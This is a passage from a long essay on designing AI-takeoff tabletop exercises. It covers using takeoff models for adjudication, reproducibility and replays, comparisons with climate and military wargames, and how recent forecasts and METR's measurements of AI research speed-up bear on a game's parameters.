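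A third arrangement gives the model to the players as a planning tool. In March 2023, the Dutch and German public health institutes tested software from an EU project called PANDEM-2. *A Hospital Resources Model for Pandemic Planning & Preparedness* (Green, Beishuizen and colleagues) describes how users could choose measures such as vaccination or limits on movement and compare up to six simulated outcomes side by side. *Using system dynamics to support a functional exercise for pandemic preparedness* (Green, Beishuizen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants worked through a scripted scenario. The model doesn't appear to have changed the script. An AI exercise could likewise give each company a small takeoff model to plan with and leave the actual results to the adjudicator, so that the company's forecasts could be wrong, as real forecasts often are.

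### How far this carries over to AI

Climate modellers agree that carbon dioxide accumulates but disagree about how much warming each tonne causes. The most disputed setting in C-ROADS therefore changes the size of the result but not its general shape. In a takeoff model, the disputed setting can change the shape, because software progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Epidemic models have such a threshold too. A disease spreads if each case infects more than one other person and dies out if it infects fewer. Epidemiologists can estimate that number from case counts during an outbreak, and they have seen many outbreaks. But nobody has yet observed AI research running without people for long enough to measure r.

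The difference in data is just as large. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that C-ROADS closely reproduces measurements going back to 1850, and Climate Interactive lists current sources for emissions, concentrations, temperature and sea level. The Arizona organisers took their disease settings from the 1918 flu and adjusted the contact rates until the model infected about as large a share of people as that pandemic did. This match gives the model only limited support, because contact rates that reproduce one total can still give a wrong estimate of what closing a campus would do. AI modellers have several years of data on training compute and time horizons, which can help them set the starting growth rate. These data are much less useful for predicting what happens once AI does most of the research, which is when most of the game takes place.

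Players' moves are also much easier to enter in World Climate, because a pledge is already a model input. Nobody has to judge whether a delegation succeeds in cutting its emissions, since C-ROADS calculates what happens if it does. In an AI exercise, moving computers to safety work is almost as easy to enter, but stealing a rival's weights or cheating on a treaty needs a ruling first. World Climate would need such rulings too if India's team could secretly burn more coal than it had promised.

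Another advantage of World Climate is that players in the second round replace their first pledges with new ones for the same period up to 2100, so a typing error or an unrealistic pledge in the first round does no lasting damage. In most AI exercises, the second turn begins where the first one ended, and an early mistake keeps growing. The Arizona exercise is closer to these AI exercises, since its epidemic resumed from the point where the players had stopped it. The exercise also gave players in different places different information, whereas everyone in World Climate looks at the same graph.

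The negotiation is therefore the part of World Climate that designers of AI exercises could copy most directly. Teams playing governments and companies would have to agree on limits to training runs and chip production for the next five years. Each team would state its limits as numbers, the facilitator would enter them in a takeoff model, and the teams would see the resulting path of AI capability before revising the deal. The facilitator should show at least two paths, one with r above 1 and one with r below it, because the deal's effect depends on r. Cheating and theft would require a different game or an adjudicator willing to rule on them.

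## What reproducibility means in a game

If a World Climate facilitator enters the same pledges twice into the same version of C-ROADS, the projected warming is the same both times. Strictly, reproducibility means only this, and a takeoff model can provide it for an AI exercise. But people who call a game reproducible often mean more. They may mean that two adjudicators would rule the same way on the same move, that games with different players end the same way, or that the result is true of the real world. The table applies all four claims to the company that moves half of its research computers to safety work.

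| Claim | In the example | Does a model secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same computation gives the same output | Entering the move twice gives a gain of 0.23 twice | Yes, if the organisers keep the program, the settings and any random draws |
| Two adjudicators rule alike | Both announce that the company is 12 days behind its rival | Only if both turn the move into the same inputs |
| Games with different players end alike | Every group's company makes the same move and loses the race | No |
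| The result is true of the world | A real company would fall 12 days behind | No |

Even getting the same output requires some record-keeping. The wargamer John Hanley notes in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) that different analysts can run a simulation on the same input and get the same output. But he warns that in some combat models, a tiny difference in the input leads to very different results later. Organisers therefore need to save the exact inputs, not just the rounded figures they announced. They also need a copy of the program, since developers change their models, as Climate Interactive did with C-ROADS in 2023. If the program uses chance, they also need the random seed, the starting number it uses to generate all its random draws.

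Two adjudicators using the same program can still rule differently, because each must first turn the move into numbers. One may enter 0.5 as the share of research computers that the company keeps on capabilities, while the other asks what the safety work involves and enters 0.6. In the spreadsheet with d = 1, the company is 0.22 orders of magnitude of effective compute behind a racing rival after a year with the first entry, and 0.17 behind with the second. Designers can prevent this by writing down beforehand how to treat safety work that also makes the AI more useful. To check whether their instructions are clear enough, they could have two adjudicators separately score the same dozen moves from an old game and count how often both enter the same numbers.

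Different groups of players will still reach different outcomes. Peter Perla, another contributor to the same volume, describes plays of a wargame as "repeated, not replicated". He adds that when a result recurs, analysts have to find out why before treating it as an insight about the real world. The cause may be a mistaken rule that every group played under.

### Three facilitators and 43 games

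Intelligence Rising shows how rulings can differ when much depends on the facilitator. Three people who had helped design the game ran the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse. The core rules stayed much the same, but the facilitators differed in how they resolved some actions, such as nationalising a company, and in how they decided how safe an advanced AI system was.

Rulings like these can decide a game. If one facilitator let the US government take over an AI company in a single turn, while another made the government spend a year in court, the two groups would be playing governments with very different powers, and comparing their strategies would be misleading. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this variation makes the facilitators' experiences less comparable. The facilitators also regularly exchanged lessons, so when all three agree about what tends to happen,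 their accounts aren't independent evidence.

The players also varied, and included students, insurers and staff of AI companies. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, but conference games had between 20 and 60. Some games took place online and others in person, where players tended to be more creative. If the companies behaved more recklessly in one facilitator's games, the cause could have been the facilitator, the players or the dice.

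Better records might have helped to separate these causes, but the facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. On the form, they describe the main events and record how strongly each of 11 themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, featured in the game. A completed form helps a facilitator remember a game, but nobody could recompute a ruling from it.

The organisers also missed a quick way to measure the problem. According to their list of games, ten of the 43 had two or three facilitators. If each facilitator in those games had privately written down a ruling on the same move before they conferred, the team would have learned how far their judgements differed. This would have taken a few minutes per game.

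A takeoff model would have been of limited help. It would mainly have standardised the pace of AI progress, which the game's technology tree and dice already largely did. The models described earlier have no equation for nationalisation or for whether an AI system is safe, so the facilitators would still have had to make both rulings. A written rule would have been more useful, such as one that gives an AI system a fixed chance of being safe for each turn of safety research behind it.

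The safety rulings also affect what readers can learn from the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between rivals. This is plausible, but a facilitator who already believes that rushed AI is dangerous will tend to rule against teams that race, which will teach players that racing ends badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that their facilitators pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly.

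Consistent results don't show that a game's assumptions are accurate. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in this game than in their own median forecasts, so that players would consider the possibility. Several years later, they found to their chagrin that the faster pace had been more accurate than those forecasts. They could not have learned this in 2020 by replaying the game.

### Replaying a game with one move changed

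The organisers of an AI exercise can rerun the whole game after the event if they save every move in the team's own words, the numbers the adjudicator entered for it, the random seed, and any computed result that the adjudicator overruled. A rerun with no changes only checks that the log is complete, but they can also change one move and keep everything else the same.

In the spreadsheet with d = 1, a company that keeps half of its computers on safety work for a year gains 1.05 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the organisers change only the first turn, so that the company races for those three months, it gains 1.09. If they change only the last turn, it gains 1.11. Racing for one turn adds slightly more at the end of the year than at the beginning because AI has made research faster by then.

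A log also helps separate the effects of the players' choices from luck. Suppose that in each turn, a coin toss for each company either halves its software progress or raises it by half. After a year, the company that chose safety will be ahead of its racing rival in about one game in six. Someone who saw only one game, in which the safety company won, could conclude that safety work speeds up research. If the organisers rerun the year with the same coin tosses for both companies, the racing company always finishes ahead, by 0.09 to 0.39 orders of magnitude depending on the tosses. They can also keep the players' moves and rerun the game with a thousand new seeds. If the safety company wins about 170 of those reruns, its win in the original game was probably due more to the coin tosses than to its strategy.

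Organisers can isolate the effect of one changed move only if the program keeps the random draws for other events the same. If the program takes every draw from one long list, a changed move that cancels an attempted theft also removes a draw, so every later event gets a different one. The program can avoid this by giving each team and each type of event its own list, with a fixed place in it for every turn.

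A more serious limitation is that a replay keeps the other teams' moves the same. If the company had raced in the first turn, its rival might have raced harder, or the government might have stepped in. The replay is therefore most reliable for the turn in which the move changes, and less reliable with each later turn. The organisers could instead reload the game at that turn and let a new group play on. Hanley suggests representing repeated plays as a tree, with a branch for each set of choices and its consequences. With a saved game, a group could add a branch in the third turn without playing the first two again.

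A fixed model also makes it easier to compare groups. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) randomly gave teams in a US-China wargame one of four versions of an AI-enabled weapon system, with higher or lower accuracy and a well or poorly trained crew. The teams then set the weapon's rules of engagement. Organisers of an AI exercise could randomly assign groups to d = 1 or d = 0.5 and see whether players negotiate earlier when AI progresses faster. With free adjudication, the fast and slow games might end up at a similar pace, because an adjudicator can easily soften a result that seems too extreme.

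### SIGNAL, a game without an adjudicator

Some researchers have removed the adjudicator. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues observe in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs that may not collect data rigorously. Their alternative, SIGNAL, is an online game in which three players lead invented countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, the players compete to build infrastructure, gather resources and avoid losing territory.

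In the wargame SIGNAL, fixed rules determine the result of every move. Few actions involve chance, which gives the researchers more control, according to slides from the wargaming conference Connections UK. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) explains that the program saved every message with the game's number, the round and the phase of play. The researchers could therefore work out afterwards whether players had used nuclear weapons, and how early, without relying on anyone's notes.

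*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used 425 games to test whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games, the two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The regression results imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in each group.

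Even 425 games leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the extra weapons runs from lowering the odds of nuclear use by a third to raising them by more than half. The players also knew which round was the last, when they could strike without fear of retaliation. Excluding that round lowers nuclear use to about 61 per cent of games without the extra weapons and 66 per cent with them, a difference that could still easily be due to chance.

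Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed people using scenarios similar to the game's. In the survey, the extra weapons did significantly increase the likelihood of nuclear use. Both methods treated participants consistently but produced different results. Ideally, Reddie and Goldblum would have checked those results against real cases, but there are hardly any. The same is true of AI takeoff, so a designer could run hundreds of consistent games and still not know whether they resemble what will happen.

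### CSIS's Taiwan games

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) reports on 24 runs of a tabletop game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used the same analytic rules in every run to decide combat, rather than a referee's judgement. Three runs used the base scenario, and the designers varied their assumptions in the others. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

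Luck still played a part, since the game used spreadsheets and 20-sided dice, according to the US television station WNEP. The three base runs could differ because of the players or the dice, and three runs are too few to tell which mattered more. In the other 21 runs, the changed assumptions could also have caused differences. However, fixed rules, unlike a referee's ruling, would let an analyst with a record of the moves reroll the dice for a decisive battle a thousand times and see whether the losing side had been unlucky.

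CSIS has continued the series with a set of games about a Chinese blockade, published in 2025, and another about nuclear deterrence in a war over Taiwan, both listed on its *Wargaming and Scenarios* page. The nuclear games show how differently players can behave in the same situation. According to the CSIS text reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), every game started in the same place, but they reached five kinds of outcome. In 12 games, the Chinese team faced a crisis because its invasion was failing, and in seven, it recommended using nuclear weapons. In two of those seven, the US team withdrew and accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan.

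A reproducible game doesn't have to end the same way each time. In the CSIS games, some teams turned to nuclear weapons when an invasion failed and others didn't, which is useful to know. If all the games had ended alike, CSIS would have had more reason to suspect that its rules, rather than the players' decisions, determined the outcomes.

### Studying decisions or collecting statistics

Some wargamers think this interest in repetition overlooks the purpose of a wargame, which is to study human decisions. Hanley notes that no war has ever repeated itself, so a simulation that always gives the same outcome isn't necessarily a better representation of war. He thinks a single game can still be useful because players consider many alternatives while choosing one. Frederick Hartman, writing in the same volume, adds that the human variation central to most wargames is not repeatable.

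*Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between useful data, realism and engaging play, so making games comparable can make them less realistic or less engaging. Its example is the International Crisis War Game, in which teams respond to a crisis that involves cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Researchers script the adversary's behaviour so that they can compare the teams, which means that no team faces a live opponent. An AI exercise that copied this design would have to script the rival company, which would remove the live race that most players came for.

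Consistent rulings make human decisions easier to study. Suppose two teams, each playing a company, make the same move, but different adjudicators tell one that it is six weeks behind and the other that it is 12 days behind. If the first team gives up its safety work and the second continues, an analyst can't tell which was more committed to safety. If both teams hear the same figure, any difference in what they do next is much more likely to come from the players. Gary Schnurrpusch makes a similar point in Downes-Martin and colleagues' volume by comparing an adjudicator to a baseball umpire. Batters may dislike the umpire's strike zone, but the game is a good one if he applies it consistently to both teams.

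The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* compares well-designed experimental games to chess, which allows deep creativity within strict rules. The comparison is less convincing for AI exercises, because teams playing governments often invent new kinds of moves, which chess players can't do. But a designer can leave the moves open and fix only how AI capability responds to them. Players could still propose a treaty that nobody had thought of, and two groups that proposed the same treaty would see the same effect on AI progress.

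The wargamers are right, though, that most AI exercises will never produce useful statistics. Suppose organisers want to know whether a slower takeoff raises the share of games that end in a treaty from 50 to 70 per cent. They would need about 186 games for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 games in just under four years, so at their pace 186 would take about 17 years. SIGNAL reached its numbers by moving online and paying most of its players, and Whetzel and colleagues report that team members still had to be on call to fill empty seats. Replaying a logged game takes almost no effort by comparison, so most organisers will probably learn more from rerunning the games they have than from trying to collect hundreds of new ones.

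## Hidden assumptions and false precision

Rerunning an old game repeats its assumptions as well as its moves, so if the designer set the pace of AI progress too high, every rerun has the same error. Whether anyone finds the error depends partly on what the designer means by calling the model "open".

Publishing a model's code lets a programmer with a week to spare trace any result to the line that produced it. Stating the assumptions in words helps more people, and the AI Futures Model's website does this and also lets visitors change the settings. But even a fully public model can be opaque to players, because they have only a few minutes between hearing a result and planning their next move. That is perhaps enough time to take in five assumptions, and the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters.

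### The black-box argument

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), written by three wargamers at the US Naval War College, argues against relying on models in wargames. Data about future wars is incomplete and speculative, so any model of one depends on assumptions. Many of these are hidden in code, so analysts cannot fully explain or question the model, and the assumptions compound over days of simulated combat. People trust the output too much because its detailed charts and probabilities look scientific. Players start trying to beat the algorithm, and commanders carry the wrong lessons into real plans. The paper describes a human adjudicator's reasoning as "transparent, debatable, and adjustable".

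Compton and colleagues have in mind simulations of thousands of ships, aircraft and sensors. Takeoff models are much smaller, so the argument may not fully apply to them.

The point about data applies even more strongly to AI. Compton and colleagues accept using models to work out which sensors can detect which ships, because that is mostly physics. The nearest equivalent in an AI exercise is counting chips and calculating how many copies of an AI they can run. But there is nothing as solid as physics for calculating how much faster research goes with twice as many AI researchers. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its parameter values are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

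Developers of takeoff models tend to publish their equations, so the complaint about buried code mostly doesn't apply to these models. But developers can also make assumptions without realising it. The timelines model behind AI 2027 implicitly treated software improvements as never getting harder to find. If AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. The forecasters later wrote that they had not realised they were assuming this, so even an honest list of their assumptions would have omitted it.

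Compounding is at least as serious a problem in takeoff models as in combat models, because takeoff models are built around a feedback loop. The worry about beating the machine is less serious, because it applies most to simulations that script the enemy, where players learn to defeat an enemy who doesn't exist. In an AI exercise, a team could still learn to exploit the equations, but live opponents would be trying to stop it.

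The forecasters themselves guard against false precision. In December 2025, Eli Lifland set his median date for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. His 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo pushed his own dates back by a year. An adjudicator who announces the model's date without adjusting it is therefore trusting the model more than its developers do.

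A game does need some precision, though. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes the same trade-off in writing the scenario. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to think through, even if it probably won't happen. Players can't respond to "some time between 2027 and 2085", so the adjudicator has to pick a date. This does harm if players leave the game believing that date, as some people later believed the death toll from Event 201.

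### The expert's model is hidden too

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that human rulings are transparent. An adjudicator who rules that the company is "about six weeks" behind can give reasons that players can dispute, such as that talented researchers matter more than chips. But the players, and perhaps the adjudicator, can't tell what growth rate the ruling was based on, whether the same rate applied to the rival last turn, or what the ruling would have been if the company had moved a quarter of its computers instead of half.

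Readers can trace a change in a written model's forecast to changes in its assumptions. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model, the date of the superhuman coder under Lifland's median settings moved back about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The developers attributed about two of those years to AI helping research less before it fully automates coding. They attributed the other three, in roughly equal parts, to revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and counting experiment compute as an input to research. No expert could give such a breakdown of a change of mind. With the model, a reader can accept the first change and reject the others.

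Compton and colleagues partly accept this, since their department has experts agree on tables of combat probabilities before a game, and those tables are small written models.

However, writing a model down can push aside judgements that deserve some weight. In December 2025, Kokotajlo noticed that his model's dates clashed with his own sense of where AI was heading. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model's later dates. Eleven months later, his forecast had returned to 2027. Nobody knows yet whether that forecast is right, but an adjudicator who feels that a computed result is wrong should at least write the objection down.

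### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. One of the main objections was to how the model extended METR's time horizons into the future. The simplest method assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. AI 2027 also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In titotal's view, AI 2027 had not justified this curve well, and the curve largely determines the forecast regardless of the data.

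The arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. Then n doublings take

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total never exceeds 50 months, and at 50 months the time horizon is infinite. Going from one hour to about a year of full-time work takes 11 doublings, which is 55 months at a steady pace and 34 on this accelerating curve. If today's time horizon were 64 times shorter, AI would need six more doublings, which would add 30 months at a steady pace but only about seven on the accelerating curve. The accelerating forecast therefore depends little on the measurement of what AI can do today, which is the best evidence forecasters have.

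The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. With the other parameters at their median values, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in September 2028 at a steady pace and in January 2027 on the accelerating curve.

The AI Futures Project published a response to titotal (mentioned on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *AI Futures Project* page) and kept an accelerating curve in its newer model. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it gives no reason to think that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should be 10 per cent shorter than the last rather than 2 per cent.

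Users of the newer model can choose a steady pace instead. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, that choice moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. But he noted that time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, and even steady doubling at that rate would put its arrival in 2030. The dispute therefore matters less if the recent pace continues.

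In the December 2025 model, AI also speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives than it did in the old model. About half of the difference came from a bug in how the old model's code interpolated the speed-up between today's AI and the superhuman coder, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of method.

A game built on the older model would have had all of these problems, and its players would have had no chance of spotting them. Reviewers spent months reading the code to find them, so designers need to get that kind of review done before the event.

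### Forecasts that moved within a year

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved far in the other direction. The table gives median dates for the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can replace all human AI researchers.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029, SAR in 2031 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
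| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

In April, the AI Futures Project said that progress in coding had been faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this second change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. Anyone who ran the updated model would have seen the earlier date, but not the judgement about one AI system that contributed to it.

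The August update brought the dates forward slightly, and the AI Futures Project published a much larger change on 10 November. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on an AI news blog, all of the project's forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's earlier median was about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. thezvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting.

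Suppose an organiser builds a game on Kokotajlo's December forecast, starts it in January 2027 and uses three-month turns. The Automated Coder arrives in the twelfth turn and the Superhuman AI Researcher in the seventeenth at the earliest. Few exercises last more than eight turns, so the players would finish with AI that still needs human engineers. On the November forecast, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during the first four turns. Players using the December forecast might spend the afternoon on export controls and jobs, while those using the November forecast would have to decide who gives orders to an AI that can do all of its company's research.

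The organiser could avoid most of this problem by starting the game at a milestone instead of a date, as the AI Futures Project's own exercise does. The date still affects how many chips the companies have. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as METR's simple timelines model assumes, a company that reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 has about one forty-sixth of the compute it would have if it got there in 2031. It can run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so its takeoff could be slower.

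In the AI Futures Model, however, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, because some of the same parameters drive both. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, and part of him thought a late takeoff should be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then. An organiser who brings the milestone forward by four years and changes nothing else ignores the question of how the arrival date affects takeoff speed.

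An organiser who leaves the settings unchanged can still get a different forecast if the model's defaults change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, January 2026) explained that the model's website had switched its default parameters from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion. At the time, the two men's medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. Anyone who had used the defaults without recording whose they were could have thought the forecast changed because of new evidence about AI.

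### How much AI now speeds up AI research

The biggest reason for the November change was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

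METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. People still led the work and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Other estimates from 2026 differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Some of the estimates in the table come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

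| Estimate | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | 1.15 to 1.3 | His earlier expectation for 2026 |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Its own estimate, about six weeks before METR's |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Its own estimate, without the newest internal models |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 |
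| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Progress on well-defined tasks |
| Anthropic's staff, in informal polls | About 12 | How much more productive they feel |

The last figure can be consistent with the others. If AI makes just over half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest at its old speed, the whole company becomes twice as fast. Waiting for experiments could easily account for the rest. METR still treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

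A better measurement would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that such an experiment is hard to organise, although METR thinks it would be extremely informative.

METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program can grade, not to messier work. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. But if AI takes over more of the research, progress could accelerate further. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

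Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. His reasons may justify the secrecy, but it weakens the case for written models, because a designer who publishes every line of a takeoff model must still take its most important starting value on trust.

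Public information can also be misleading. In its earlier scoring of AI 2027's predictions, the AI Futures Project estimated the speed-up from AI at 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted, according to Second Thoughts. In November, it concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump in capability and no lasting acceleration. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of models the company had not released.

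### Which settings are still defensible

The two-line spreadsheet used earlier can test the estimates. Its first-turn gain of 0.27 orders of magnitude (0.15 from hardware and 0.12 from software) is close to the growth rate before the acceleration. Modellers roughly assume that benchmark scores rise linearly with orders of magnitude of effective compute. If so, 1.9 times the old pace is 0.51 per turn. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, so hardware still contributes 0.15 and software must contribute 0.36, three times as much as before.

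METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times implies software progress at 1.7 to 5.5 times its old rate. For a game that starts at the end of 2026, a designer can defend any value in that range for Anthropic. The old 0.12 is now too low, and multiplying it by the 12 from the staff polls would give a value that is far too high. But METR studied only one company, so a designer who gives every rival the same acceleration is guessing. A team that plays a company with weaker AI should probably start with a smaller acceleration.

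The evidence is less clear about how quickly the speed-up grows. After a year, software research is 2.4 times as fast under the spreadsheet's slower setting, which is within METR's range, and ten times as fast under the faster setting, which is well outside it. But the faster setting is closer to Anthropic's total progress over the year, which was about 2.05 orders of magnitude by the same conversion. The faster setting gives 1.66 and the slower one 1.26. Neither setting matches a company that speeds up early in the year and then holds its pace.

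METR's figures also don't show whether progress would accelerate or fade once AI does all the research, because people still direct the work at Anthropic. After the report, a designer can still defend a value of r above or below 1. The evidence has narrowed the range for a game's first turn much more than for its last.

It does help with one move that players are likely to make, which is to agree on a treaty banning the use of AI in AI research. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, the ban would cut Anthropic's pace from twice the old rate to about 1.2 times. The true figure could be lower, since researchers already had some help from AI in the years used for comparison. An adjudicator who trusted the polls would have divided the pace by 12 and greatly overstated the treaty's effect.

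### Ranges, dice and a list of assumptions

Most designers will have to run their games before anyone settles these numbers, and the simplest remedy is to give ranges. Compton and colleagues recommend running simulations before a game so that adjudicators have a range of likely outcomes to draw on. This works well for a battle because it ends, but AI progress carries over to the next turn, so the range widens. If Anthropic kept up the lowest pace in METR's range for a year, its effective compute would grow about 25-fold, compared with about 1,700-fold at the highest pace, and no player can plan for both.

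The ends of a range can also mislead. An adjudicator who wants a cautious estimate might set five parameters at their 10th percentiles. If the parameters are independent, the chance that all five are that low is one in 100,000. The adjudicator may then present a nearly impossible world as the cautious estimate. Ranges are most useful in the information players receive, such as an intelligence briefing that puts a rival two to six months behind.

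Running several models can show which results depend on one modeller's choices. Suppose three models all estimate that the company's safety work delays it by less than a month, but their estimates of how long a pause holds range from one year to five. The adjudicator can then announce the delay with some confidence and warn players that the length of the pause is uncertain. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three takeoff models described earlier share nearly the same research equation, and an error in it would affect all of them.

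Running one model with several people's settings takes less work than running several models, because the adjudicator has to learn only one program. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog found it interesting that its three forecasters predicted quite different takeoff speeds from similar information. Using all three forecasters' settings shows players how far informed people disagree, but it doesn't reveal differences that come from the structure of the model.

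Neither method gives the adjudicator a single number to use in the next turn, but rolling a die does. Before play, the organiser rolls for the parameters that matter most and keeps the results in a sealed envelope until the end. For the opening pace, a 1 could mean 1.3 times the old rate, a 2 or 3 could mean 1.7, a 4 or 5 could mean 2.2, and a 6 could mean 3. A second roll could decide whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research. If a 1 or 2 means that it accelerates, the chance is 33 per cent, close to the 38 per cent of Lifland's December simulations in which progress accelerated.

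The organiser should roll for the pace once per game, not once per turn. Rolling every turn would give a four-turn game only one chance in 1,296 of running at the highest pace throughout, compared with one in six for a single roll. Fast and slow turns would mostly cancel out, so nearly every group would play in a world of middling progress. The way research works is also unlikely to change every three months.

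This is probably the best of the remedies for a game about decisions. Like real governments, players don't know how fast AI will progress and have to work it out from what happens. They also can't exploit a number they don't know. But the odds on the die are still somebody's opinion, and players who roll a fast takeoff may leave convinced that takeoffs are fast. The organiser should open the envelope in the discussion afterwards and describe what the other rolls would have meant.

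Dice don't help players understand the assumptions that stay the same in every game. A short page handed out before play is enough for those. An assumption belongs on the page if a team might choose differently after learning it was wrong. For the spreadsheet, the page might look like this.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| AI progress starts at 1.3 to 3 times its 2024–25 pace. A sealed roll decides the exact figure. | Everything happens sooner or later than in the game. |
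| A company that halves its research computers keeps 71 per cent of its software progress. | Safety work costs more or less time than the game suggests. |
| Companies learn nothing from their rivals' research. | The gaps between teams are too wide. |
| The spreadsheet does not calculate whether an AI is safe. The adjudicator decides. | A team's safety work may earn too much or too little. |
| The designer last checked these numbers in November 2026. | A newer forecast may have replaced them. |

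A player can read this page in two minutes and ask about the line that affects the next move. The page won't include assumptions the designer hasn't noticed, like the one about diminishing returns in the AI 2027 model. Before the event, the designer could ask someone who disagrees with the forecast to read the spreadsheet and add a missing assumption. The date at the bottom is also useful, because an organiser who found a December 2025 page in November 2026 would know to look for a newer forecast before using the page.

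## Time at the table and the ability to challenge a result

A player who disagrees with an assumption on the list still has to say so, and someone has to answer while the other teams wait. This takes time that players could have spent on their next move. If four teams each argue about a result for three minutes, they use 12 minutes of a 30-minute round. An organiser who wants players to be able to object has to make time for it.

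### Where the minutes go

The table divides up a 30-minute round with four teams, each making two moves that affect AI progress. The figures are invented, but an organiser can replace them with real ones by timing a rehearsal.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Teams discuss and decide | 14 |
| Adjudicator collects the moves and asks what they mean | 4 |
| Adjudicator puts them into model terms | 5 |
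| Computer runs the model | Under 1 |
| Adjudicator turns the numbers into a description | 3 |
| Adjudicator announces and explains the results | 3 |

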